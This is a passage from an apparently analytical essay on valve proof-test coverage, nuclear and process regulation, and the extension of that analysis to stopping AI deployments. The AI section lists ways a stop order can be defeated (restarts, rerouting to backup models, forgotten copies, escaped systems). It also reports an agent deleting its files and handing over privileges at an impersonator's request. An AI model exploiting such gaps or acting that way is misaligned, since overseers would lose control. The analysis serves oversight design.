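The total assumes the test result is always right. To allow for wrong results, the analyst answers ten weighted questions, such as whether the plant has defined what counts as a pass and whether anyone checks the position indicators. The example scores 0.89, which reduces the coverage to about 0.58. If leaks did no harm on this pipe, the same calculation would give 0.72.

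The scoring is lenient. A "no" still earns half the points, so a plant that answered "no" to all ten questions would score 0.5 and could claim a coverage of 0.32. The scoring also gives more weight to paperwork than to measurement. Defining the pass criteria has a weight of 10, while measuring how far the stem moves has a weight of 5. To answer the questions, the analyst must at least explain where the number comes from, so another engineer can dispute a particular answer.

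None of the ten questions is about the person who carries out a manual test. Kriescher asked four engineers to estimate the chance of a human error during a valve test. Their estimates averaged about 1% under good conditions, with a detailed procedure and a competent tester, and about 35% with a poor procedure, difficult surroundings and inadequate competence. Kriescher pessimistically assumes that every such error hides a fault.

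The effect on the example valve depends on whether the error repeats. If a tester misses 35% of the detectable faults by chance, the next test, three months later, will probably find them, and the PFDavg rises only from 0.0175 to about 0.019. If the procedure is wrong, for example because it tells testers to read an indicator that does not track the valve's position, every test misses the same faults. Coverage is then 0.39 and the PFDavg is about 0.025.

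### Counting failures in the field

Plant records should be the best evidence because they cover valves in actual service. Kriescher obtained usable records for 387 valves with a combined 54 million hours of operation. The most common dangerous failure was failure to close, followed by slow closing and then leaks. In one of his three datasets, these made up 71%, 16% and 13% of dangerous failures. If 70% of the failures to close are stuck valves, and a partial stroke finds all of those and 80% of the slow valves, its coverage for that dataset is about 62%. If it finds none of the slow valves, the coverage is 50%.

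These records bias the coverage figure upward. Most companies do not test for leaks, so many leaks are never recorded. The failures that a partial stroke cannot find are therefore the most likely to be missing from the count of all failures. If a plant began testing for leaks, its calculated coverage would fall, even though neither the valves nor the partial strokes had changed.

How the plant tests its valves also affects how they fail. Rausand and Lundteigen note that regular partial strokes may keep seals from sticking but wear out parts such as solenoids. If the plant also closes its valves fully less often, failures to close completely or to seal may become more common. A coverage figure derived from valves that close fully every year may therefore be too high for valves that close fully every four years, even though a high figure is often used to justify that longer interval.

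Nigri and colleagues had a much larger sample, 9,995 valves on which a manufacturer's customers carried out three tests in succession. The first was a partial stroke of at least 15 degrees, a sixth of the quarter turn that closes the valve. Then came a full stroke, and then a full stroke under operating conditions:

| Test | Reported failures found | Main fault | Cumulative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
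| Partial stroke | 62 | Stuck stem or blocked air line | 60% |
| Full stroke | 10 | Slow closing because of a bent or crimped air line | 70% |
| Full stroke under operating conditions | 21 | Leaking seat | 90% |

The three tests found 93 failures, and the partial strokes found 62 of them, or 67%. The published coverage is lower, at 60%, because the calculation adds an estimate of the failures that none of the tests found. To make this estimate, Nigri and colleagues started from the number of valves that customers returned in 2017, assumed that half of all failures are dangerous, and subtracted the 60% of dangerous failures that the manufacturer says its self-checks catch. If the self-checks caught only 50%, the same 62 findings would give a coverage of 48%.

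The returned valves also point to a lower figure. Of 479 failures, 287 were leaks "of various types", 176 were valves that stuck, and 16 were slow valves. If all the leaks were dangerous, a partial stroke could have revealed at most 40% of these failures. The article also says it narrowed the test samples to pharmaceutical plants, but it still divides by all 9,995 valves. The order of the three tests is more useful to an engineer than the percentages, because two further tests found another 31 failures after the partial strokes had finished.

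### How far the published figures differ

The estimates discussed so far cover a wide range, as does one from exida's *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing*. exida is a safety consultancy, and its handbook gives a common type of ball valve 1,980 hidden dangerous failures per billion hours, of which a partial stroke reveals 880. For the example valve, with the same test intervals as before, the different figures would give these results:

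| Source | Basis | Coverage of a partial stroke | PFDavg of the example valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kriescher, cautious assumptions | Part-by-part analysis | 36 to 44% | 0.024 to 0.027 |
| exida | Consultancy's handbook | 44% | 0.023 |
| Rausand and Lundteigen | Checklist with illustrative figures | 58% | 0.018 |
| Nigri and colleagues | Manufacturer's records and assumptions | 60% | 0.0175 |
| Kriescher, generous assumptions | Part-by-part analysis | 54 to 80% | 0.010 to 0.020 |

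The highest partial-stroke figure that Kriescher found in earlier publications was 70%, while published full-stroke figures range from 35 to 90%. The figures vary partly because some analysts include a leak test and others do not, and some assume a valve that has to seal tightly. Kriescher warns that manufacturers' manuals often quote a full-stroke coverage that is valid only with a leak test, which the plants using the figure never carry out. Coverage also depends on the fluid and on the valve's operating history, maintenance and surroundings, according to the supplier's post on Emerson Exchange 365, and a general handbook figure can reflect few of these factors.

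A high coverage figure makes a valve or an automatic test device easier to sell, and it saves the operator money by postponing shutdowns. Nigri and colleagues work for INAIL, Italy's public insurer against workplace accidents, but their failure counts come from the company that sold the valves. Technis, a consultancy with its own failure-rate database to promote, has reported that manufacturers understate failure rates by a factor of more than three. Understating every rate equally would leave the coverage unchanged, but leaving out particular kinds of failure, such as leaks, would distort it.

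Rausand and Lundteigen had no product to sell, but they offer their figures as an illustration of the method. None of these sources followed a group of valves through years of partial tests and then took them apart to see what the tests had missed. Without such evidence, a cautious engineer would use a figure near the bottom of the range, or at least check whether the valve still met its target at that figure.

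### Estimating coverage from two kinds of test

An operator that records both partial and full tests can estimate coverage from its own equipment. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010) show how in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, using oxygen transmitters instead of valves. Their example system feeds nitrogen into a room to keep the oxygen level too low for a fire but high enough for people. Six transmitters measure the oxygen, and the safety function works as long as any two of them do. Every three months, technicians do a partial test by inspecting the transmitters and running some electronic checks. Once a year, they do a full test by checking the measurements themselves.

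The example assumes four such installations over four years, or 96 transmitter-years. The partial tests find 16 failed transmitters and the yearly full tests find 35. Dividing 16 by the total of 51 gives 0.31, but this is too low. Partial tests take place after three, six and nine months, so a failure in the last three months of the year goes to the full test even if a partial test could have revealed it. The 16 failures therefore represent only nine months out of twelve, and the estimate has to be scaled up:

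C = (12/9) × 16/(16 + 35) ≈ 0.42

About five of the 35 failures that the full tests found were of a kind that a partial test can reveal.

The estimate is imprecise, even with four years of records on 24 transmitters. Brissaud and colleagues point out that a confidence interval can be calculated, and for these counts a standard 95% interval for the share of failures that the partial test reveals is about 27% to 60%. Shutdown valves fail far less often than these transmitters, so a plant would need many more valves, or many more years of records, to get an estimate this precise.

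With a coverage of 0.42, Brissaud and colleagues calculate the following results:

| Tests | Partial tests at | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|
| Full test only | None | 0.0103 |
| Evenly spaced partial tests | 3, 6 and 9 months | 0.00206 |
| Better-spaced partial tests | 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1 months | 0.00187 |

A partial test that misses more than half of the failures still cuts the PFDavg by a factor of five. Most of this reduction comes from having six transmitters, because the function fails only when at least five of them have failed at once. Removing some of the failed transmitters every three months makes such a combination much less likely. For a single transmitter with the same failure rate, the same tests would reduce the PFDavg only from about 0.22 to 0.16.

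The spacing of the partial tests matters for a similar reason. Failures that these tests cannot reveal build up during the year, so the system is closest to losing its fifth transmitter towards the end. Later partial tests remove the failures they can reveal when those failures are most dangerous. Moving the tests later, without adding any, lowers the PFDavg by about 10% and the highest probability of failure during the year by more than a quarter. A single valve would not benefit, because even spacing is already best for it.

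All three PFDavg results assume that the transmitters fail independently, and Brissaud and colleagues leave common-cause failures to later work. If one failure in ten disabled all six transmitters together, for instance through a shared calibration mistake, those failures alone would give a PFDavg of about 0.018 with evenly spaced tests, nearly nine times the calculated 0.00206.

The coverage estimate does not depend on the number of transmitters, but it requires the full tests. An operator with only the partial-test records would know of 16 failures. If the full tests would have found five more, the partial test reveals practically every failure. If they would have found 35 more, its coverage is 0.42, and if they would have found 55 more, it is 0.30. The partial-test records are the same in all three cases. More partial tests would show more precisely how often the failures they can detect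 occur, but would provide no information about the failures they miss.

The formula also assumes that the full test finds every failure. If both tests miss a failure, it isn't counted in the 51, so the true coverage is lower than the estimate.

### What an earlier test leaves to find

The coverage of a full-stroke test depends on whether a partial-stroke test came first. Suppose a group of valves has 100 hidden dangerous faults. The partial-stroke test would find 60 of them, and the full-stroke test would find 80, including the same 60. Done alone, the full-stroke test has a coverage of 0.8. If the operator runs the partial-stroke test first and repairs the 60 faults, the full-stroke test finds only 20 of the remaining 40, so its coverage is 0.5. The test itself is just as good, but the operator has already repaired the faults that were easiest to find.

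exida works through the same effect with its handbook figures, since customers had asked why the coverage of their full test fell when they introduced partial strokes. Of the 1,980 hidden failures per billion hours, a full stroke alone reveals 60% and leaves 792. After a partial stroke has revealed 880, there are 1,100 left, and the full stroke still leaves the same 792. It therefore reveals 308 of the 1,100, or 28%. The tests that Nigri and colleagues describe followed a similar pattern. Their first full stroke revealed about 24% of the failures that they calculated were left after the partial strokes.

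An engineer who overlooks this can greatly overestimate the valve's reliability. Applying the thorough test's coverage of 0.8 to the 40 faults left by the partial test gives 32 found and eight remaining, when 20 actually remain. If the example valve had these coverages and stayed in service for 20 years, the failures that neither test reveals would contribute 0.04 to its PFDavg, but the mistaken calculation would give 0.016.

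Engineers need to read test records with the same care. To interpret a result, they need to know which tests came before it, how long ago those tests took place, and what the operator repaired after them. In Nigri and colleagues' sequence, the first full stroke found ten failures in 9,995 valves, but the partial strokes had found 62 just beforehand. Anyone who saw only the full-stroke result might conclude that the valves hardly ever fail, or that full strokes are not worth the cost.

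## How safety regulators have treated tests that fall short of the real event

Regulators may have to decide whether an operator's claim of credit for a partial test is sound. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) starts from the operator's reliability calculation and checks whether the tests support it. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts from a fixed schedule of valve tests, and operators have to justify postponing one. The NRC also learned from motor-operated valves at American reactors that a test can move a valve through its full travel and still miss a dangerous fault.

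### What British inspectors check

HSE wrote its guidance on proof testing for specialist inspectors of onshore major-hazard sites. These inspectors must verify that the operator follows good practice, so they can compare the assumptions in the operator's PFDavg calculation with the test procedure, the dates of past tests and actual repair times.

Apart from the risk of destroying equipment or endangering workers, HSE gives three reasons why a test may reveal less than the calculation assumes. Operators cannot test some components in the usual way while the plant is running, and no direct test can reveal some failures. Some test methods are also inadequate, for instance because they do not check duplicated channels separately or never check whether the automatic diagnostics work. HSE allows "other methods" besides direct tests, provided the system still reduces the risk as much as required,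 and does not treat any of these limits as a reason to reject the system.

The model for partial tests is the valve example in HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*. An operator who follows it has to say whether the partial test detects each failure mode, rather than just quote an overall coverage figure, and an inspector can challenge each "yes". HSE also restricts the formula to systems with no more than one demand a year and no more than two per proof-test interval, and frequent partial tests do not relax these limits. If the full test sets that interval, as HSE's advice on partial tests implies, a valve with a full test every four years can have at most one demand every two years.

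HSE's *Discipline guidance* says that a major-hazard site's safety report should also state how often the operator runs proof tests and how it derived that frequency, and should justify any frequency that does not follow the standards. The operator may illustrate its maintenance with one representative safety function linked to a major accident. One well-documented example is weak evidence about the site's other functions, so the report cannot replace an inspection. SAFTENG's *Principles for proof testing of safety instrumented systems in the chemical industry* describes a checklist for inspectors that came out of research HSE commissioned on proof testing.

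### Part-strokes at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants test their valves under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) operation and maintenance code, known as the OM Code. It covers pumps and valves that shut a reactor down, keep it shut down or limit the consequences of an accident. According to Power Magazine, many of the OM Code's requirements used to be part of an ASME code that dealt mainly with inspecting welds and components. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a, makes the OM Code binding and adds conditions. NUREG-1482, 2020 guidance from Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, explains how to apply both.

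The operator must normally test many valves every three months by moving each one all the way to the position it needs for its safety function. If that is impractical while the reactor is producing power, the operator may wait for a cold shutdown, when the reactor is off and cool, or, if it is impractical then too, for a refuelling outage. An operator that can move the valve only part of the way at power may do a part-stroke then and the full stroke at the shutdown or outage. Operators' test tables have separate codes for part-strokes and full strokes, so an inspector can see which one a valve receives.

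This rule does not depend on a coverage figure. On a process plant, a higher coverage figure can justify a longer wait for the full test. A nuclear operator must carry out the full stroke at the outage regardless of how many faults it claims the part-stroke can detect. The rule is cruder than a coverage calculation, but an optimistic estimate cannot delay the full test.

Operators do not need permission each time they postpone a test, but they have to record the reason. In the late 1980s SCE&G, a utility in South Carolina, asked the NRC to exempt some valves that the utility could not fully stroke at power. The NRC pointed out that the rules then in force already allowed the utility to wait for a cold shutdown. SCE&G withdrew its requests and turned them into written justifications for the delay.

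In NUREG-1482, NRC staff accept a justification for postponing a test if the test could cause an unnecessary shutdown, put undue stress on equipment, challenge the safety systems or shorten the plant's life. Their examples include valves that workers cannot reach, tests with a high potential to trip the reactor, tests that would endanger staff, and tests that could not give a meaningful result with existing technology. An operator may not postpone a test just for convenience. The NRC can also have outside experts review the justifications. For example, Brookhaven National Laboratory (BNL) evaluated those of one operator and recommended follow-up actions.

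A cold shutdown may be too short for all the postponed tests. NRC staff expect a "good faith" effort, and suggest that valves tested at one shutdown be tested last at the next. At a refuelling outage, the operator must finish the postponed tests before the plant returns to normal operation, except those that can only be done as the reactor powers up.

### Valves that passed without flow

Even a full-stroke test proved inadequate for motor-operated valves. In these valves, an electric motor turns a stem that pushes a disc across the pipe. A torque switch protects the valve from damage by cutting the motor when it pushes harder than a set limit. If the limit is too low, the motor stops before the valve has closed.

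The required test was to open and close the valve and time the movement, usually with no pressure or flow in the pipe. In an accident, however, the valve might have to close against a rush of water or steam, which presses the disc sideways and makes it much harder to move. Suppose a valve needs 15 kilonewtons of force to close in an empty pipe and 60 in an accident. If its motor and switch allow only 40, the valve will pass every test but jam in the accident.

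In 1985 the NRC told operators to check the switch settings of motor-operated valves in several important systems. From the early results, its staff estimated that valves would fail under accident conditions far more often than anyone had thought. Meanwhile, the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory was testing full-size valves against the flow from a simulated pipe break. Its preliminary results suggested that the industry's equations for choosing a motor might underestimate the force needed. The laboratory also doubted that tests at low or moderate pressure could establish the right settings.

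In response, the NRC issued Generic Letter 89-10, *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (1989). It asked operators to determine the highest pressure difference each valve might face in normal operation or an accident, set the switches accordingly, and test the valve at that pressure or flow where practicable. An operator that could not test a valve this way had to document why, describe what it would do instead, and still stroke the valve without flow. It could rely on analysis until suitable test data became available. The NRC wanted the programme finished within five years or three refuelling outages, whichever was later.

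Even the new test did not reproduce the worst accident. Some valves have to close after their own pipe has broken, and the NRC asked operators to include the break in their calculations rather than simulate it. It also recognised that operators might be unable to test valves at the reduced voltage that an accident could cause, so the switch settings had to allow for the lower voltage.

By 1996 operators had tested large numbers of valves with and without flow. The NRC's *Periodic Verification of Design-Basis Capability of Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valves* (1996), known as Generic Letter 96-05, reports that design weaknesses had caused some valves to fail during the tests. Others had worked, but analysis of the measurements showed that they might not have worked in an accident. The letter gives no count of either group, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

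The NRC had accepted the old test for years, but its staff wrote in a memo that they had concluded tests "beyond those previously accepted" were necessary to satisfy the regulations. A valve could therefore have passed every approved test even though the results provided almost no evidence of whether it would close in an accident.

### Too little movement or the wrong conditions

A part-stroke test is inadequate because it exercises too little of the valve. A full stroke without flow exercises the whole valve but is also inadequate, because the conditions are unrepresentative. A test is representative if its conditions are close enough to a real demand that equipment that would fail in the demand also fails the test.

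A check valve lets fluid through in one direction only, and testing it with forward flow alone can miss a fault. NUREG-1482 describes a case in which the disc inside comes loose and drops to the bottom of the valve. The valve can still pass a forward-flow test because water gets through, but nothing would stop the water from flowing back. The NRC therefore requires operators who use the code's monitoring programme for check valves to test them in both directions.

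Testing more of the equipment does not make the test conditions more like the real event. A motor-operated valve that is too weak for accident flow will pass every test done without flow, even if each test moves it through its full stroke. The usual calculation assumes that faults develop over time, but this one may have been present since the valve was installed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the spring in the valve from the earlier example is too weak to close it against full flow. The valve's average chance of failing on demand then rises from 0.0175 to about 0.067, and no number of tests without flow could bring it below 0.05. A second valve of the same design might have the same fault.

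Valve tests on process plants can fall short of a real emergency by covering only part of the valve's travel or by taking place without normal flow and pressure. A partial-stroke test on a running plant has real fluid and pressure in the pipe but covers only the first part of the travel. A full-stroke test during a shutdown covers all of it, but often in an empty pipe. Passing both tests therefore does not prove that the valve can finish closing against full flow. Nigri and colleagues describe field tests in which a final full stroke under operating conditions still revealed failures after both of the other tests.

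Operators can also make a test unrepresentative by preparing the equipment for it. The NRC calls this preconditioning, and treats it as unacceptable if it changes the result or hides the condition the equipment was in beforehand. At one plant, workers lubricated the stems of four valves before timing them, and the NRC issued a violation. The lubrication might have made the valves move faster in the test than they would have in an emergency.

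Preconditioning can also be accidental. At another plant, one switch moved two valves together. Operators used it once to time valve A and again to time valve B, so valve B had always just moved when they timed it. If valve B tended to stick after three months without moving, the first movement would have freed it before anyone could notice. The NRC issued a violation here too, although the plant had tested both valves every quarter.

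Some preparation before a test is acceptable, for example to protect workers or prevent damage. Under NRC guidance, if a diesel engine's cylinders tend to collect water, operators may clear it before a planned start. They still have to start the engine several times exactly as they find it. They should also consider how much water they removed, since a large amount might have stopped the engine from starting in an emergency.

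### Measuring the margin

In Generic Letter 96-05, NRC staff approved an approach that did not require operators to keep repeating tests at accident pressure. The operator regularly measures how much force the motor can deliver, which does not require flow through the valve. It then compares the result with the force the valve would need in an accident, as established by earlier tests or analysis. In the example above, a measurement of 40 kilonewtons against the 60 needed would reveal the weak valve, even though it had closed without difficulty.

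The motor's force has to exceed the required force by a margin, because both figures can be wrong or change with age, for example through measurement error or worn lubricant. The NRC's *Inaccuracy of Motor-Operated Valve Diagnostic Equipment* (1993) dealt with error in the measuring instruments. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, found that gate valves typically need more force than their makers had predicted, and that this force can rise with repeated strokes before levelling off. A test on a valve that has hardly moved may therefore underestimate the force it will need later.

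Operators still have to determine the required force. In 1996 the NRC approved EPRI's method of predicting it without a test at each plant. Operators could also test some valves and apply the results to a group of similar ones, a practice covered in the NRC's *Information on Schedule and Grouping, and Staff Responses to Additional Public Questions* (1994). In the same document, staff said that no operator had adequately justified relying only on tests without flow to show that its valves would continue to work in an accident.

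Grouping works well for faults that the valves share. If a wrong equation has made all 30 valves in a group too weak, testing any one of them under accident conditions will reveal it. But if only three of the 30 have a fault, a random sample of five has a 57% chance of missing all three. The NRC had reason to worry about such differences, because some valves needed significantly more force than apparently identical ones that operators had tested.

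Most American operators agreed in 1996 to pool their work in a Joint Owners Group. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its members tested valves at their own plants over five years to find out whether friction increased with age. The results are valid only within the group's programme, because the data are limited and operators analysed them in different ways. The magazine also reports that operators did not always use valve-specific factors when calculating the force each valve needed.

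Operators have to rely on sampling for valves that a small explosive charge opens or closes, because each charge fires only once. The OM Code requires them to test 20% of these valves every two years and forbids charges more than ten years old. An operator that chooses a different fifth each time tests the whole group in ten years. Until then, its confidence in the untested valves depends on how closely they resemble the tested ones.

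### The operators' case and the regulators' reply

Operators object to fuller tests mainly because of their cost and risk. Chemical Processing's *Get full value from partial stroking* (2007) says the reasons for partial-stroke tests amount to "trying to save money". In the nuclear industry, some valves are inside reactor buildings that operators fill with nitrogen to prevent a hydrogen explosion. To reach these valves, workers have to let the nitrogen out and later replace it, which can delay the restart. Other tests would require stopping the large pumps that circulate water through the reactor, which wears the pumps and prolongs the outage.

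The second argument is that the tests themselves can reduce safety. Some reactors have two emergency injection systems that draw water through one shared valve. If that valve stuck shut during a test at power, both systems would be unavailable. In other tests, staff would have to restore the equipment by hand if an accident happened partway through. Tests at accident flow can also cause damage, as EPRI found with some of its valves.

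A simple calculation shows when frequent testing becomes counterproductive. If a valve has λ hidden dangerous failures a year and each test takes it out of service for a time d, then with a full test at every interval T

average unavailability ≈ λT/2 + d/T

Testing more often lowers the first term but raises the second. The total is lowest when T = √(2d/λ). For the example valve, with 0.02 failures a year and a four-hour test, the best interval is about 11 weeks. Unavailability is 0.0043 with quarterly tests, 0.0105 with yearly tests and 0.024 with weekly tests. For a valve with a tenth as many failures, the best interval is about eight months. The calculation leaves out damage from testing and the chance that a test trips the plant, both of which favour longer intervals.

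The regulators largely accept the argument about risk. In NUREG-1482, NRC staff say the risk of a quarterly test may outweigh its benefit and refer operators to a method for comparing the two. They consider it impractical to remove the nitrogen or stop the circulation pumps just for a routine valve test. In 1996 they declined to call tests with flow the preferred method for periodic checks, partly because of the damage they can cause. HSE lets the operator choose a test, provided the system still meets its target and the calculation accurately accounts for what the test misses.

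The NRC has been less accommodating about cost. In 1989 it estimated that each operator would need about 2,000 hours to plan and report on its programme, not counting the tests themselves. The NRC normally has to show that the safety benefit of a new requirement for existing plants justifies the cost. It did not do this full analysis for the 1996 letter because it considered the work necessary to comply with existing rules. In its view, operators had always had to ensure that the valves would work in an accident, and the old test had not shown that they would.

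The NRC allowed operators to do some tests less often once the tests revealed more. ASME developed a scheme that replaced the quarterly timed strokes of motor-operated valves with a stroke at least every refuelling outage and a diagnostic test at longer intervals. The 2009 edition of the OM Code made this scheme mandatory. The NRC accepts up to ten years between diagnostic tests, but within the first five years or three refuelling outages, whichever is longer, the operator must review whether its intervals are adequate. For the valves that matter most to safety, the operator must also show that stroking them less than once a quarter adds acceptably little to the risk of core damage. The NRC (2020) tells its inspectors to pick a sample of power-operated valves at each plant and check that the operator tests them as the regulations and its own commitments require.

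## What has to stop in an AI deployment

An engineer can list the ways a shutdown valve can fail by going through its parts, because the valve does one job in one place. An AI deployment runs in several places at once, and the company that receives a stop order rarely controls all of them. A regulator therefore needs to know what has to stop, and how it could keep running, before judging how much of the stop a drill has tested.

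### Six places to intervene

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes six stop sites for an agent, and first separates the model from the program that runs it. A model that "sends" an email only writes a request, and the program that holds the password to the email account carries it out. That program is conventional software, so revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection will stop it, whatever the model writes.

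The model and the program usually run on servers that belong to different companies. In the table, the provider is the company that runs the model, and the deployer is the company that uses the agent in its business.

| Stop site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Provider | The model produces no further output | The program may carry out instructions it already has |
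| Interfaces to tools | Deployer | The agent loses a tool, such as a payment system | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | That copy of the program ends | The program can start again elsewhere, and the model still serves other customers |
| The model's servers | Provider | The model answers no requests | The program keeps running, and so do tool calls it has already issued |
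| Compute hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Nobody can run the model on the withheld processors | Processors already in use, since export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | All the equipment on that supply goes off | Effects elsewhere remain, and the logs may be damaged |

Stopping a model's servers also stops the model, because it can't produce output without them. But a provider may be able to cut off one agent's output while the servers keep answering everyone else.

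The hardware entry is mostly a proposal. Some researchers want processors that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation. Without renewal, the processor would stop, much as a shutdown valve closes when its solenoid loses current. Present deployments keep running until somebody stops them. Perez notes that the protection would depend on who decides about renewals and what evidence they have.

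### One task during a stop

Suppose a retailer's agent is reordering stock from 40 suppliers. For each one, the model writes an order, and the program sends it and pays a deposit through the retailer's bank. At 2 p.m. the provider receives a stop order and halts the model's servers. By then the agent has finished with 12 suppliers. The bank is processing deposits for two more, the program is about to send an order the model has just written, and 25 suppliers are still waiting.

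The program needs a model to write the 25 remaining orders, and it now receives an error each time it calls the model. If it keeps retrying, the requests wait in a queue and the work resumes as soon as the model comes back. If the retailer has set up another company's model as a backup, the program may switch to it and continue within seconds.

The order the model has already written still goes out, because sending it does not require the model. The bank completes its two deposits for the same reason. To prevent both, the retailer would have to revoke the program's access to the bank and the ordering system, and the bank might already have accepted the payments by then.

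Scheduled jobs are easier to overlook. For example, the agent may have scheduled the retailer's payment software to pay each supplier's balance at midnight if the supplier has confirmed the order. The software would then pay for up to 15 orders ten hours after the stop.

The retailer might then shut down the program's server. Cloud systems often replace a failed server automatically, and unless somebody has changed the settings, they do the same after a deliberate shutdown. A few minutes later a new copy of the program starts in another data centre, reads the task list from the retailer's database and continues where the old one stopped.

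A halt at any of the six sites does not cancel the orders or return the deposits. Perez calls such effects the "blind spot" of a stop. The retailer's staff have to reverse them by hand, so they need to know what the agent did. If they cut the power first, they may lose the log that shows which payments were in progress. It would be safer to block access to the bank and the ordering system, cancel the scheduled jobs, turn off automatic replacement, save the logs, and only then shut down the program. Process plants also shut down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators want to prevent.

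### How a stop can fail

The table below lists ways an AI stop can fail, most of them hidden dangerous failures. It is an illustration based on the six sites and the retailer's example. Unlike a valve analysis, it has no failure rates, since nobody appears to have collected any.

| Failure | How it defeats the stop | Why it can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete inventory | Staff stop every copy on their list, but another copy keeps running | The forgotten copy works normally |
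| Expired credentials | The account or digital key needed to issue the stop no longer works | Nobody uses it between stops |
| Unreachable partner cloud | Another company also serves the model and does not receive the instruction or act on it | Ordinary business does not use the emergency contact |
| Automatic restart | Software replaces the servers that staff have halted | The same software keeps the service reliable every day |
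| Rerouting | The program switches to another tool or model | Engineers added the backup to prevent outages |
| Work already released | Tool calls and scheduled jobs finish without the model | They are in other companies' systems or other software |
| No way to select | The order covers only some users, and the company cannot tell which | Normal service does not require the distinction |
| No authority | Nobody who knows of the danger may order the stop | The question arises only in an emergency |
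| Unknown operator | The victims cannot tell whose system to stop | The operator may not know that its system has escaped |
| Stop too late | The harm is complete before the halt takes effect | A slow stop does no harm on a quiet day |

A complete inventory is difficult because many parties are involved. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it for customers. Controls at large cloud platforms don't apply when people run a model on their own hardware, and a developer that has published a model's files for anyone to download cannot count the copies. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and finds that 15 rest on technology already in commercial service, but this readiness depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

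The failures also develop differently. An inventory becomes less accurate as staff add servers, so the chance of a gap grows between checks, roughly as the chance of a seized valve does. A credential fails on a fixed date. If a key lasts one year and staff check and renew it every two years, it is expired half the time, which is far worse than the 0.02 a year in the valve example. A missing legal power was never there, like the spring that was always too weak to close the valve against full flow.

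Perez illustrates the lack of authority with an imagined kitchen fire. An agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child who has no account with the service. An emergency button on the oven would solve that problem, but a stop that anyone can trigger remotely is open to abuse. In a documented case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to the owner's.

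He also looked for missing authority in a public database of AI incidents. Two language models independently classified about 1,400 incidents, and he kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of these, nothing stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop would have been possible but was absent, and 506 of those lacked legal authority. That share is large partly because he counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. In cases involving agents or physical harm, the technical means were usually missing. The database contains few cases where a system was stopped quickly, before any harm occurred, so the 80% is not the failure rate of a stop order.

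A stop may come too late even if the equipment works. An agent that sells a client's investments may finish before the client has read the first confirmation. People with the power to stop something also hesitate. Perez cites aviation figures showing that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. A drill that begins when someone gives the order leaves out the delay before it.

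### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American developer Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers had access to Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, but kept its other models available. According to Perez, Anthropic had no way to separate users by nationality.

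Several accounts give times for the stop. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) relies partly on an unnamed source at Anthropic. Two websites that collect service notices have copies of notices from Anthropic and other companies. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) reproduces a notice from Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests to AI models. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports the return of Fable 5.

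| US Eastern time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Government telephones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take the models down | Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written directive | Anthropic |
| 12 June, by about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| 13 June, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | Pingoru |
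| 1 July | Fable 5 is available worldwide again | Bove |

Users therefore lost access about nine hours after the telephone call and within about four hours and 40 minutes of the written directive. The stop may have been faster. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) shows a notice from Anthropic stamped 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. If that time is in Coordinated Universal Time, the company posted the notice at 8:50 p.m. Eastern, three and a half hours after the directive.

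None of these intervals measures how long the technical work took. Officials had already spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, and its chief executive was still arguing with the government after the company learned that export rules were coming. The 90 minutes passed without a stop, but Anthropic was disputing the demand, so we can infer little from the delay about how fast its equipment works. For a regulator who needs the models off in 90 minutes, though, a legal delay matters as much as a technical one.

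The government had ordered a partial stop, but Anthropic could carry out only a complete one. An ordinary shutdown valve that can close fully can also make a partial stroke, because it passes through the first fifth of its travel on the way to closing. Stopping only some of a model's users, however, requires the extra step of identifying them. After the withdrawal, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality.

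A company can sometimes choose which of its own projects to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Perez reports that OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest of the development continue. OpenAI could presumably list the projects it had to sort, whereas Anthropic would have had to sort members of the public by a characteristic it had no way to check.

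The June stop also depended on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which offered the two models to its own customers. In a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS told those customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. If the request had not reached AWS, people could have kept using the models there after Anthropic had closed its own website and API. But AWS was probably more willing to help than most companies would be, since a report from Amazon had prompted the government to act, according to Axios.

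According to Netlify's notice, programs were still sending requests to Fable 5 through its gateway more than six hours after users had lost access. The requests failed, so the stop was working, but the programs were still running. Their owners could switch them to another model, and AWS encouraged its customers to keep using other models. Switching is harmless if the aim is to take two models out of service, but it would defeat an order meant to stop something an agent was doing.

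### The agents that entered Hugging Face

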